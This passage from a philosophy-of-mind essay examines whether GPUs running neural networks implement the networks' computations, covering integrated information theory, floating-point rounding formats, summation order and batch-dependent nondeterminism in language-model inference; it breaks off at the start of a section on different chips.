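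Sharing an arithmetic unit does make a causal difference. A fault in the shared unit can spoil h1, h2 and y together, whereas a fault in a separate subtractor for y would spoil only y. The network's CSA has no component for the arithmetic unit, so this difference does not affect the test's result. Someone who thinks it matters could write a more detailed CSA, with a component for the condition of every connection, and require these components to have separate regions. A GPU might satisfy part of this requirement. If the program reads the last layer's weights, 1 and −1, from memory, setting the −1 to 0 removes only the influence of h2, and y becomes 3. But the chip would still perform both multiplications with shared circuits.

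It is harder to argue that sharing stops h2 from causing y. Two people on the telephone affect each other even though the same exchange carries thousands of other calls. We could also reverse Chalmers's series, starting with one processor for 1,000 units and adding processors until each unit has its own. Any given change to h2 would have the same effect on y at every stage, so it would be odd if h2 only began to cause y when the last two units stopped sharing a processor. A GPU is somewhere in the middle of this series. A gradual series can't prove that its ends are alike in every respect, so sharing might still matter to consciousness, but for some reason other than whether one activation causes another.

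### Waves in the brain

Chalmers's demon case, like his case of the silicon circuit and the switch, assumes that we could replace neurons without changing the brain's organisation or behaviour. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, denies that we could. A replacement part might respond a millisecond late, or two parallel processes might be slightly out of sync. Functional similarity is a matter of degree, so he thinks it is a mistake to ask how accurate a perfect duplicate must be.

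Chalmers replies that, because of noise, a neuron's response to a given stimulus varies somewhat from one occasion to the next, so a replacement that stays within that range is as accurate as the neuron itself. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons also change as they work, and that small differences accumulate over time. This is a good objection to the idea of a perfect artificial brain, but it is weaker against a GPU running a network, because the network's CSA leaves out timing.

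Godfrey-Smith conjectures that experience depends on a combination of two kinds of physical interaction in nervous systems. Neurons affect particular neighbours through synapses, and large-scale electrical rhythms, the brain waves that scalp electrodes pick up, spread over many cells at once. The spread of these rhythms might explain why our experience at any moment blends sight, touch, mood and energy into a whole.

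Some of his evidence comes from flies. Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies two objects that flickered at different rates. The flies usually attended to the larger one, and the flicker rate of the attended object showed up in their brain activity. The researchers then activated a reward circuit in the flies' brains to make the smaller object more attractive. The flies became more likely to attend to it, and a faster rhythm in their brains synchronized with its flicker. This links the rhythms to attention, but it doesn't show that flies have experiences or that the rhythms produce any. Ned Block asked why the flickering lights all around us don't noticeably disturb our experience if such rhythms are so important. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question and leaves it open.

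A GPU could calculate the strength of a brain rhythm at every point in a simulated brain. But the memory cells holding the results wouldn't rise and fall together in that rhythm, or influence one another through it. Godfrey-Smith thinks an artificial mind would need the rhythms themselves, and therefore new hardware, though it might not have to be alive. His objection differs from Wiese's, because giving every simulated neuron its own processor, wired directly to the others, would remove the shared processor but wouldn't create the rhythms. Godfrey-Smith's objection also doesn't affect the example network, whose rules don't include any rhythm.

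### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, or IIT, is a theory of consciousness that sets a stricter standard for physical systems. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) presents a recent version, which aims to account for the properties of experience in physical terms. One of these properties is unity. For example, the left and right halves of what you see belong to one scene. Supporters of IIT infer that the physical basis of an experience must also be unified, and they measure this unity with a number called Φ (phi). Roughly, they compare how a system's units affect one another with how they would do so if the influence of some units on the rest were cut. If some cut makes no difference, Φ is zero.

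Any system whose influences all run one way therefore has a Φ of zero. In the example network, x1 and x2 affect h1 and h2, which affect y, and nothing feeds back. Even a circuit with a separate physical part for each unit and no processor would have a Φ of zero. In a language model, the later layers can affect the earlier ones only through the token the program picks. For networks like these, IIT gives a low or zero value to much of the computation even before we consider how a GPU runs it.

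The processor matters more when a computer simulates something with many loops, such as a brain. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), IIT implies that a computer would probably break down into many parts with little causal structure of their own, rather than form one causal whole, whatever software it ran. Under IIT, a silicon brain with physical connections much like ours would be conscious. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) calls IIT's view of computers a particularly strong form of anti-functionalism, because it applies even to a flawless simulation of a human brain.

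Chalmers has asked supporters of IIT why a computer should have a low Φ when it can implement the same abstract machines that have a high Φ when built directly. IIT considers a system at every level of description and keeps the one with the highest Φ, so the level of the simulated machine ought to be among them. Campero and colleagues answer that Φ is low at every level because the computer's underlying components, such as the processor, carry every influence within the simulation. This can't be the full explanation, since something also lies between any two neurons. Presumably the problem is that memory cells influence one another only through a few shared circuits, so a cut at those circuits easily separates them.

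Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied IIT to pairs of systems made of simple on-off units. One system in each pair was a basic stored-program computer that simulated the other, making the two functionally equivalent. According to IIT, they were still not equivalent in experience, whatever function the simulated system had. Findlay and colleagues conclude that, if IIT is correct, a computer could reproduce our behaviour without our experience, possibly even if it simulated our neurons. Their argument assumes IIT, so it shouldn't persuade anyone who doubts that Φ measures consciousness.

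### Two tollbooths

*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (Hanson and Walker, 2020) compares two circuits small enough to check by hand. Both control a tollbooth that raises its barrier after eight quarters. Each circuit has three flip-flops (one-bit stores) and moves to a new state with every coin. Hanson and Walker chose the first circuit's labels at random and the second's so that influence runs only one way.

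| Coins | State | Circuit with feedback | One-way circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | B | 110 | 100 |
| 2 | C | 010 | 010 |
| 3 | D | 101 | 110 |
| 4 | E | 111 | 001 |
| 5 | F | 011 | 101 |
| 6 | G | 001 | 011 |
| 7 | H | 100 | 111 |

The eighth coin returns both circuits to A, which opens the barrier. In the one-way circuit, the first bit flips with every coin. The second flips when the first is 1, and the third flips when the first two are both 1. Later bits never affect earlier ones, so Φ is zero. In the circuit with feedback, every bit depends on both of the others. For example, 001 leads to 100, but if we change the second bit to get 011, the next state is 001, so the first bit becomes 0 instead of 1. Hanson and Walker calculated that this circuit has a positive Φ in all eight states.

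The two circuits are identical as automata with unstructured states, since both go from A through H and back to A, but they differ as CSAs. The rules of the one-way circuit need 2 conditionals for the first bit, 4 for the second and 8 for the third, or 14 in all, while the circuit with feedback needs 24. The one-way circuit also fails to implement the other circuit's CSA under the distinct-region condition, because the first bit of the circuit with feedback is 1 in states B, D, E and H, and no single flip-flop in the one-way circuit separates those four states from the rest.

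Chalmers's test therefore already separates the two tollbooths, as IIT does. Hanson and Walker argue that Φ depends only on the CSA, so building the same three-bit rules from different kinds of gates would not change it. They are right if we count the flip-flops as the units and leave out the gates between them. In each tollbooth, the three physical units are also the CSA's three components. On a GPU, the physical units differ from the components of the network's CSA, but Chalmers allows the chip to implement both its own register-level CSA and the network's. Under IIT, only the description with the highest Φ counts, so the network's CSA doesn't count merely because the chip also implements it.

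Hanson and Walker use the tollbooths to argue that IIT can't be tested. If we judge consciousness by behaviour, we should reach the same verdict about both circuits, but Φ is positive for one and zero for the other, so the theory is false. If we judge it by internal states instead, the only difference we can find is in the labelling that Φ already depends on, so we would be using the theory to check itself.

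"False" seems too strong to me, since nobody has observed any experience in a tollbooth. A supporter of IIT could trust people's reports and still deny that a coin counter's behaviour is evidence of anything. But then the theory's conclusions about machines are extrapolated entirely from humans. Hanson and Walker say that their argument extends to any computational theory of mind, and it does create a problem for Chalmers. Someone could claim that a GPU running a network has a mind and that a table giving the same outputs doesn't, because only the GPU implements the inner layers, but no conversation with either could confirm this.

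### Too little or too much?

None of these objections shows that a GPU breaks any rule of the network's CSA. *What we are is more than what we do* comes closest, because it denies that a simulation has any causal structure, on the grounds that it is only virtual. But when we change h2 to 4 and y becomes −1, one physical memory cell has affected another. Supporters of IIT can still say that this causal structure, though real, isn't the kind that matters for consciousness.

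Most of the objectors don't need to deny that a GPU implements the network's computation. Shiller writes that computers "might implement the right organizations for consciousness but do so in the wrong way". Wiese assumes from the start that the computer performs the right computations, and Findlay and colleagues compare systems that are functionally equivalent. They object that passing Chalmers's test isn't enough for having a mind. If they are right, his thesis of computational sufficiency is false. His account of implementation could still be correct, and a GPU could still implement a network, just as a calculator implements addition whether or not it understands numbers.

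In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar thinks that such tests are too demanding. He defends input-output functionalism, on which a brain's mental properties depend only on how the states of its output neurons depend on earlier states of its input neurons. He imagines replacing a person's brain with a computer that works through an enormous set of spreadsheets. The computer finds the present sensory input in the first column, sends the body the command in the second, and opens the spreadsheet whose number is in the third. Many functionalists would deny that this system has a mind, because its internal wiring is so unlike a brain's. Pelczar thinks it would have the same mind as the original brain. On his view, it would not matter how h2 affects y, or whether the hardware contains an h2.

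## Does rounding break the match?

In the example network, every value is a whole number between −9 and 9, which a GPU can store exactly. The activations of a trained network are more often numbers like 0.33371, and the exact result of a calculation may have more digits than the GPU can store. The GPU then stores the nearest number it can. If the network's rule requires 257 and the GPU stores 256, the GPU seems to break the rule, and in a large model this could happen millions of times per token.

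### How a GPU stores a number

Floating point is scientific notation in binary. Each number has a sign, an exponent that gives its rough size, and a fraction that gives its further digits. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, has 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 7 for the fraction. *Cruella* (2026), which designs a circuit for such numbers, notes that the format also assumes a leading 1 without storing it. If s, e and f are the whole numbers in the three fields, the value is

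(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + f/128).

For the number 3, s is 0, e is 128 and f is 64, which gives 2 × 1.5. The lowest and highest exponents are exceptions, used for zero, very small numbers, infinity and an error code called "not a number".

The fraction has the same 128 settings at every exponent, so the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at each power of two. The gap is 1/128 between 1 and 2, 1 between 128 and 256, and 2 between 256 and 512. BF16 therefore has no 257. That number lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule rounds a tie to the neighbour whose f is even, which is 256 (f = 0) rather than 258 (f = 1). So in BF16, 256 + 1 = 256. Adding 1 another thousand times, rounding after each addition, would still give 256.

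| Format | Sign, exponent and fraction bits | Bit patterns | Next number after 1 | Largest rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | about 4.3 billion | 1.00000012 | 0.000006% |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 65,536 | 1.00098 | 0.05% |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | 65,536 | 1.0078 | 0.4% |
| FP8 (one of two common layouts) | 1, 4, 3 | 256 | 1.125 | 6% |
| Four-bit element | 1, 2, 1 | 16 | 1.5 | 20% |

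The last column gives errors relative to the exact number, excluding numbers too small or too large for the format. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of 1.00012. FP32 stores it with an error of about 0.00000004, while FP16 and BF16 both store it as 1.

A four-bit element can only be 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6. If the example network stored h1 this way, the input (3, 1) would give 4 instead of 5. To cover a wider range, the four-bit formats used for inference group elements into blocks and multiply each block by a shared scale factor. MXFP4 puts 32 elements in a block with an 8-bit scale, which is always a power of two, so it uses 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per number. NVIDIA's NVFP4 has blocks of 16 and a finer scale, and uses 4.5 bits per number. According to *CertiSum* (2026), NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and AMD's MI350X can multiply MXFP4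 matrices directly. Converting a model to a narrower format, called quantization, saves memory and time but usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

*Quantifying the Effect of HCLs on a Fixed-Microarchitecture MXFP4 Accelerator* (2026) describes a circuit that compares the exponents of 32 inputs, sets the scale from the largest, rounds each input to the nearest element, and then multiplies and adds. It rounds the same inputs the same way every time because its gates, like those of the one-bit adder, follow fixed rules.

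### Two networks from the same equations

Suppose the example network accepts any real number from 0 to 3 instead of only whole numbers. Mathematically, h1 can then take infinitely many values, so the network is not a finite CSA. Chalmers thinks his framework extends fairly easily to such cases. Each component would take real numbers as values and correspond to a physical quantity that varies continuously.

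A GPU has no physical quantity that can stand for the real-valued h1. Sixteen storage cells have only 65,536 patterns, so infinitely many values of h1 would have to share patterns. The voltages in the cells vary continuously, but the gates erase this variation before it can affect y. Even an analog computer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as a machine that manipulates continuous variables, could probably implement a continuous computation only approximately, because, as Chalmers points out, physical systems are noisy. If so, no machine implements the real-valued network exactly.

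A language model receives only finitely many texts of a given length, so only finitely many real values can arise in it. We could in principle write a finite CSA with a substate for each value, as we did for the whole-number inputs. A GPU that uses BF16 still wouldn't implement that CSA, because it would need separate substates for numbers like 256 and 257, which BF16 stores as the same value.

The rounded network has different rules. Its output rule is y′ = r(h1 − h2), where r(z) is the BF16 number nearest to z. BF16 has 65,279 different finite numbers, so this rule imposes about 4.3 billion conditionals, and a working subtraction circuit satisfies them all. One of them requires h1 = 258 and h2 = 1 to produce y = 256. A chip that stored 257 instead would be more accurate, but it would not implement this CSA.

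The rules also have to specify where the rounding happens. Suppose the sum for h1 comes to 257 and h2 is 1. If one kernel writes h1 to memory in BF16, which rounds it to 256, and another subtracts h2, the GPU computes 256 − 1 = 255. A fused kernel that keeps h1 in a 32-bit register computes 257 − 1 = 256. Both programs are correct versions of the same equations, but they implement different rounded networks.

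### Which of them is the network?

The designers' equations contain no rounding, which suggests that the network's computation is the real-valued one. The training method also suggests this, because it relies on calculus. In a rounded network, most tiny changes to the inputs leave the output unchanged, and a few make it jump. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and useless for training, so engineers calculate it as if the network were smooth.

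But a training run does its arithmetic on rounded numbers. If the exact value of h1 is 257 and the GPU stores 256, the correction to the weight between h1 and y is proportional to 256. In some runs the rounding is coarse enough that engineers have to plan for it. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes training in a four-bit format, and *ReQAT* (2026) uses quantization-aware training, which adjusts a model's weights so that it works well after rounding. The resulting weights are suited to one particular rounded network.

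Other models are less closely tied to one format. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, note that developers publish one set of weights, which the serving software converts to the format it will use. One server may run a model in BF16 and another may run the same model in FP16, perhaps only because their software has different default settings.

Once a server is running, though, the program and the chip determine every rounding step, so a particular GPU is better described as implementing a rounded network. Many rounded networks then approximate the one in the designers' equations, and a model's name doesn't identify a single CSA.

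### Why nearby values can't share a substate

Ignoring the rounding might let us say that all these servers implement one computation. Under Chalmers's definition, many physical states can map to the same substate. For example, a range of voltages counts as a 1. Perhaps 256 and 257 could share a substate too, and then the differences between formats would disappear.

Suppose one component is the sum of two others, and we group all values by rounding them to the nearest whole number. If both inputs are 0.4, they round to 0, but their sum, 0.8, rounds to 1. If both are 0.1, they also round to 0, and so does their sum, 0.2. The grouped CSA needs one rule for what follows (0, 0), but neither 0 nor 1 is right in both cases.

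Narrower groups have the same problem. With groups 0.001 wide, 0.0004 and 0.0001 share a group, but 0.0004 + 0.0004 and 0.0001 + 0.0001 fall in different ones. No grouping of real numbers into intervals works for addition, except the two useless ones that put each number in its own group or all numbers in one. If two numbers a distance d apart share a group, adding the same third number to each must give two results that also share a group. The third number can be anything, so any two numbers d apart share a group. All multiples of d are therefore in one interval, which also contains everything between them, so it is the whole line.

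Grouping works for voltages because differences within a group don't affect whether a gate outputs a 0 or a 1. But addition in the network carries the difference between 0.1 and 0.4 forward, and a weight of 3 triples it. One operation in the network, max(0, …), does merge values exactly, turning −2 and −5 both into 0, but the sums before and after it still preserve small differences.

Du and colleagues tried something similar on real models. When the two highest token scores were less than 0.001 apart, their software sorted the scores into bins of that width before choosing a token. The BF16 and FP16 versions of the model agreed exactly as often as before. Rounding typically changed a score by about 0.026, so most scores would have moved to another bin anyway, and the experiment did not test wide bins. Wider bins would absorb more of these changes, but they would also treat clearly different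 scores as ties, and rounding would still move some scores across a boundary.

### What approximate implementation costs

If no grouping works, we could loosen the standard instead:

A physical system approximately implements a real-valued network with tolerance t if we can assign a number to each physical value of each component's region so that the following holds for every rule. Whenever the rule's inputs have numbers within an agreed range, the system next takes a value whose number is at most t away from the rule's exact result.

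This keeps the strong conditional but allows an error of up to 0.4% of the result, so a GPU using BF16 can approximate the rule y′ = h1 − h2 as long as the numbers stay within the format's range. An answer of 256 is close enough when the exact result is 257, but a strip of film that always shows 2 still fails the test.

But the tolerance needs a justification. The values of h1 − h2 in the original example run from −9 to 6, so a device that always shows −1.5 is never off by more than 7.5. With a tolerance of 7.5, it would approximately implement the rule for y without responding to anything. A small tolerance excludes this device, but it can't determine which network the GPU implements. If we replaced the weight 2 with 2.001, h1 would change by at most 0.003 for inputs up to 3. A GPU that approximates the original network within 0.01 therefore also approximates the new one within 0.013, along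 with infinitely many others.

A tolerance for each step also doesn't guarantee the same tolerance for the whole pass. If h1 and h2 are each off by 0.1, their difference can be off by 0.2 even before the GPU rounds it. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, and an error in one can grow or shrink in the next. Anyone who cares about the output therefore has to state a second tolerance for the whole pass and show that the GPU stays within it.

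An approximate standard is harder to apply to the choice of a token, because tokens have no in-between values. Suppose the two best tokens have scores of 5.00 and 4.98. If rounding lowers the first by 0.015 and raises the second by 0.010, they become 4.985 and 4.990, and the program picks the second token instead. Du and colleagues prove that the choice changes exactly when rounding raises another token's score, relative to the top token's, by more than the original gap between them. If the gap is more than twice the largest error in any score, the choice cannot change. Otherwise even a tiny tolerance allows a completely different word. An approximate standard that covers the chosen tokens would need to exempt near ties, and after one such tie the rest of the reply can differ.

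Chalmers's defence of approximation for minds doesn't help here, because it depends on noise. He argues that a discrete simulation of a continuous, noisy system may not reproduce what the system did on a given occasion, but will produce something the system might have done if its noise had been slightly different. The real-valued network has no noise, so it has only one correct value of y for each input, and a GPU that produces a different value has done something the network could not have done.

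### Two zeros and a shared scale

Even in a rounded network, values don't always match bit patterns one to one. BF16 has two patterns for zero, +0 and −0, which differ only in the sign bit. At the operation grain, the example network produces −0 when it multiplies −1 by x2 = 0. Both patterns can map to the substate 0 as long as the rules never treat them differently. Addition, multiplication and the comparison with zero meet this condition. If a later step divided by an activation, we would have to count +0 and −0 as separate substates, because dividing 1 by +0 gives plus infinity and dividing 1 by −0 gives minus infinity.

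Shiller raises a related concern about floating point as a possible obstacle to consciousness. He calls it a mild form of disorder because similar levels of activity can have very different bit patterns in memory. For example, the BF16 patterns for 2 and the next value below it, 1.9921875, differ in 15 of their 16 bits. This disorder doesn't affect implementation, because a component's mapping can assign its values to bit patterns in any way, and the arithmetic circuits respond correctly to both patterns.

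Block formats raise a more serious problem because they make the components' regions overlap. In MXFP4, the hardware multiplies each four-bit element by the block's scale to get a number, so every number in the block physically depends on the same eight scale bits. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats, notes that the same element bits can stand for different numbers in MXFP4 and NVFP4 because the scales differ. We therefore can't avoid the overlap by leaving the scale out of each component's region.

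Because of this overlap, changing one number in a block can change how the others are stored. According to *Cruella*, the scale's exponent is the exponent of the largest number in the block minus 2. Suppose h1 = 3 and h2 = 1 are in a block with 30 zeros. The largest number is 3 = 1.5 × 2^1, so the scale is 2^−1, or 1/2, and the elements for h1 and h2 are 6 and 2. If one of the zeros becomes 96, which is 1.5 × 2^6, the scale rises to 16. The new number is stored as 6, but 3/16 and 1/16 both round to 0, so the values of h1 and h2 are lost even though neither is connected to the new number in the network.

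The block cannot represent 3 and 96 together. To represent 96, it needs a scale of at least 16, and the smallest positive number it can then hold is 8. Implementing a CSA with a separate component for each number also requires the right behaviour in the state that combines 3 and 96, but the hardware has no such state. The same problem arises when two conversations share a block of memory.

For activations, we can avoid the problem by checking the GPU slightly earlier. *CertiSum* explains that hardware adds up the products in a wider format, usually FP32, and that converting the result to MXFP4 is a separate step. Just before this step, 3, 1 and 96 can each have their own register. If we use those registers as the components, the conversion becomes part of the rule for the next layer, which determines y when h1 = 3 and a neighbour is 96. The rule is odd because the effect of h1 depends on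 the sizes of 31 other numbers, but the definition allows odd rules and the GPU follows this one exactly.

This doesn't work for numbers that stay in a block format between passes, because the wider versions no longer exist then. *ReQAT* mentions systems that store keys and values in NVFP4, which also has a scale factor for a whole table of numbers. We can still make each element and each scale a component, because these occupy separate cells, and the GPU implements that CSA. But the keys are then products that we calculate from its components, and they can't vary independently of one another. We could also treat a whole MXFP4 block as one component with 2^136 patterns, but then we could no longer say that each key has its own region.

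Shiller's separateness constraint also excludes the block formats, since it doesn't allow even small overlaps. The formats do better on Mallah's test, which is whether the state behind one component reveals the values of others. The scale reveals roughly how large the largest number in the block is, but not which number it is or what the others are. The single number in the Number Mapper's register reveals far more, so it seems wrong to treat the two cases alike.

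### One model in two formats

The difference between formats often changes the output. Du and colleagues ran language models on the same prompts in BF16 and FP16, using the same GPU and always picking the highest-scoring token. Repeated runs in one format were identical to the last bit, but 49% to 100% of the prompts led to different text between formats, depending on the model and the task. The six models in their main comparison had 1.1 billion to 7 billion weights, so the results may not carry over to the largest models.

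With TinyLlama, the smallest of the six models, 59 of 100 mathematics problems produced different text. In 30 of these 59 cases, the top two tokens had exactly equal scores in BF16 where the texts first differed. For most models, the first different token was around the fortieth. The two versions produced the same text until then, although their underlying numbers differed from the start.

Both the arithmetic and the stored weights contributed to the mismatches. When only the arithmetic changed to FP32 and TinyLlama's weights stayed in BF16, the texts matched for 42% of the problems. When the software stored the weights in the two formats but did all the arithmetic in FP32, the texts matched for 88%. The remaining disagreement presumably came from small differences between the two sets of weights.

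Average accuracy can hide these changes. Qwen2.5-3B solved 27 of 100 problems in BF16 and 28 in FP16, but it solved 9 problems only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16. On programming tasks, by contrast, the same model's two answers both passed or both failed 97.6% of the time, although their text was identical in only 26.2% of cases. Llama-3.2-3B, with the prompt format it was trained for, switched between right and wrong on only 2% of problems.

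Changing the format sometimes does much more damage. Qwen2.5-7B gave a different first token on every prompt, and some Qwen models produced unstable activations in FP16, including "not a number" values. One likely reason is that FP16 has only five exponent bits and can't hold numbers above 65,504, whereas BF16 reaches about 3 × 10^38. Du and colleagues suspect that the format used in training also contributes, but they didn't check how these models were trained.

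Under the exact test, the BF16 and FP16 versions are different computations. 256 + 1 is 257 in FP16 but rounds to 256 in BF16, so the two follow different rules even on prompts where they produce the same text. They also differ at the coarsest grain, where the only component is the reply, because the rule must give one reply for each prompt and the two versions give different replies to some prompts. Both approximate the same real-valued network, which may be enough for someone who only wants working programs to call them the same model.

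Chalmers states the thesis that some computations are enough for a mind in terms of a class of automata, any one of which would be sufficient. The BF16 and FP16 versions of a model could both belong to that class even if they are different computations. But anyone who relies on this has to say how far the class extends. It would be strange if a different word at the fortieth token made the difference between having a mind and not having one, and almost as strange if a version that produces "not a number" still qualified. Quantization has many steps between these extremes, and the definition of implementation gives no reason to draw the line at any of them.

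## Does the order of addition break the match?

What a network computes depends on the order of its additions, as well as on its number format and where it rounds. Since BF16 rounds 257 to 256, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Rounded addition is therefore non-associative, meaning that regrouping three or more numbers can change their sum. Swapping two numbers never does, since a + b and b + a round to the same result.

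The order of addition can change the sum in every floating-point format. *Revealing Floating-Point Accumulation Orders in Software/Hardware Implementations* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an FP16 example in which 0.5, 512 and 512.5 add up to either 1025 or 1024, depending on the order. GPUs usually keep their running totals in FP32, which makes the differences much smaller, but FP32 still rounds 16,777,216 + 1 to 16,777,216. The rules of a rounded network therefore have to specify an order for every sum, and a GPU that adds in another order may break them.

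### Sums as trees

Each of the 12,288 inner units in a layer of Qwen3-8B adds up 4,096 products. If one thread did all of a unit's additions in sequence, much of the GPU might stand idle, so a kernel can divide the sum into segments, add up the segments in parallel and then combine the partial sums. The additions form a tree, with the products as its leaves and an addition at each fork. Even if the products stay in sequence, there are about 10^2460 possible trees for 4,096 of them. For just eight numbers, 256 and seven 1s, four trees give four results in BF16:

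| Grouping | Last addition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time from the left | 256 + 1 | 256 |
| Two groups of four | 256 + 4 | 260 |
| Pairs, then pairs of pairs | 258 + 4 | 262 |
| All the 1s first | 256 + 7 | 264 |

The exact sum is 263, which BF16 doesn't have, so an adder that rounded only once would give 264.

Developers rarely publish their trees, but Xie and colleagues built a tool, FPRev, that finds them by experiment. It replaces two of the numbers being added with M and −M, where M is so large that adding small numbers leaves it unchanged, and sets the rest to 1. Suppose there are four numbers, with M first and −M third. Adding from the left gives M + 1 = M, then M − M = 0, then 0 + 1 = 1. Adding in pairs gives (M + 1) + (−M + 1) = M − M = 0. The output is the number of 1s that entered the sum after M and −M cancelled. Repeating the test with M and −M in other positions reveals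 the whole tree.

Two machines with different trees must therefore give different sums for at least one of these test inputs. The strong conditional covers that input even if no text ever produces it, so the machines implement different CSAs however often their outputs agree. On the three GPUs that Xie and colleagues tested, the summation functions of the machine-learning library PyTorch all used the same order, but matrix multiplications through NVIDIA's cuBLAS library did not.

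### Inside the matrix units

In a matrix unit, the tree of additions is part of the circuit. In *MMA-Sim*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked out the arithmetic of ten GPU generations, eight from NVIDIA and two from AMD, which have no exact public specification. Nine algorithms reproduced every floating-point matrix instruction bit for bit on more than a million sets of random inputs per instruction. Some instructions add the products one after another, while one on an AMD chip adds each group of four in pairs and then adds the group totals in sequence.

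Many instructions instead perform a fused sum. The unit lines up all the terms with the largest one, cuts off the digits beyond a fixed position and adds what remains. The order of the terms within a fused sum doesn't matter, because the cut depends only on the largest term and the remaining digits add up like whole numbers. But a fused sum produces no rounded partial sums, so a chip with such a unit fails at the operation grain if the CSA has a component for every partial sum. It can still pass at the layer grain.

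Successive chips from one manufacturer can follow different rules for addition. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) models AMD's first generation of data-center GPUs with matrix units as rounding each exact sum once, the second as adding in pairs, and the third as aligning all the terms before adding them. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) provides separate models for nine NVIDIA chips. *Hawkeye* (2026) finds the order of addition inside matrix units by making groups of products cancel out and checking which cancellations leave the total unchanged. Each unit follows its own rule every time. The remaining variation comes from the software, which divides large sums among units and threads and then combines the parts.

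### Threads that finish in any order

An atomic add is an instruction that adds a thread's number to a shared total in memory. The hardware guarantees that every number is added, but it doesn't guarantee the order. Suppose three threads hold 256, 1 and 1, and the total starts at 0. If the 256 is added last, the BF16 total is 258, and otherwise it is 256.

A GPU that works this way doesn't implement a layer-by-layer CSA. The summands are fixed when the step begins, so the rule must give one next value, but the GPU sometimes produces 256 and sometimes 258. A weaker test that required the right transition in "most" situations would help only if one result were far more common than the other. The GPU still implements its register-level CSA, because memory response times count as inputs at each tick. But the second stage of a two-stage implementation fails, since the same network state can lead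 to two different next states.

We could try to make the order of arrival an input too, but that order doesn't exist yet when the step begins. Chalmers objected on similar grounds to Putnam's use of later conditions at the rock's boundary. Using the order of arrival is less suspicious here, because it only selects between 256 and 258, and the summands determine those two options. But at the layer grain, it still uses information from inside the step. A finer CSA avoids this by treating each arrival as an input to its own step.

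Thread scheduling seldom changes the order of addition in a forward pass. Yuan and colleagues suggested that it does, and that this explains why language models give varying answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, quotes and rejects this explanation. In its test, a GPU multiplied the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times and produced identical bits each time, although many threads ran at once.

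Kernels can avoid atomic adds with little loss of speed. There are usually enough separate sums to keep every core busy, so each core can compute whole sums by itself. When there aren't, the kernel can split a sum into fixed segments and combine the partial results in a fixed order. Thinking Machines reports that a typical forward pass contains no atomic adds, though the backward pass of FlashAttention, used only in training, often does.

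### Other people's requests

On a GPU, the other requests in a batch can change a request's result, because kernels often add in different orders for small and large batches. In exact arithmetic, the order would make no difference. When a batch is too small to occupy all the cores, the kernel may split each sum among several of them. The software may also switch to a different matrix instruction, which groups the additions in its own way. A kernel is batch-invariant if it produces the same bits for a request whatever the batch size.

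Attention needs a stronger guarantee, because its sums run over positions in the text and the software may process a text in pieces. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 positions, with 80 positions already stored and 48 new ones. Processed together, the 128 positions fill four blocks. If the kernel handles them separately, it needs three blocks for the stored positions and two for the new ones, which changes how the terms in the sums are grouped.

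Thinking Machines gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open-weight model. The temperature was 0, so the program always picked the highest-scoring token. The replies, each 1,000 tokens long, came in 80 versions, and the most common version appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other 8 gave it as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were the same.

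Thinking Machines concludes that nearly all language-model services give inconsistent answers at temperature 0 mainly because their load varies, which varies the batch size. Its experiment is strong evidence that this is true of the server it tested, since changing the kernels removed all the variation. But the experiment used one prompt and one model, and it didn't measure any commercial service, where requests may also go to different kinds of chip.

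For the test, take the sum of 256 and seven 1s again. Suppose the kernel adds the numbers one at a time when the batch is large and in two groups of four when it is small. One conversation's state contains the eight numbers but doesn't determine whether the next value is 256 or 260. The GPU therefore doesn't implement the CSA for a single conversation as we described it before. It does implement a larger CSA with an extra component b for the batch size:

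s′ = 256 if b is large, and 260 if b is small.

The batch size, unlike the order in which threads finish, is fixed before the pass begins. The software also stores it as a number, so it can have its own region. Normally the rule needs only the number of other requests, not their contents. Some kernels add differently depending on a request's place in the batch, so for these we need another component to record the place.

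The next value of b depends on which new requests arrive and which conversations have just ended, and a conversation ends when its own copy of the network produces an end token. To predict b, the automaton therefore has to include all the other users' requests, with their tokens, keys and values. We can avoid this by treating b as an input, like the random number in sampling, which makes other users part of the conversation's surroundings. The definition of implementation allows both choices, and the GPU passes the test with either.

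The choice of automaton could matter more for minds. Chalmers suggests ascribing mental properties to a physical system together with a CSA, not to the system alone. If only the whole server's automaton counted, a hundred strangers' conversations would count as a single candidate for a mind merely because they change the last digits of one another's sums. That seems a good reason to treat the batch size as an input.

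### Different chips and different numbers of chips

Yuan and colleagues also varied the hardware in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025). They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion weights on five sets of mathematics and programming problems, again always picking the top token. They tested each model in 12 configurations, using two or four GPUs, either A100 or L40S, and batches of 8, 16 or 32.

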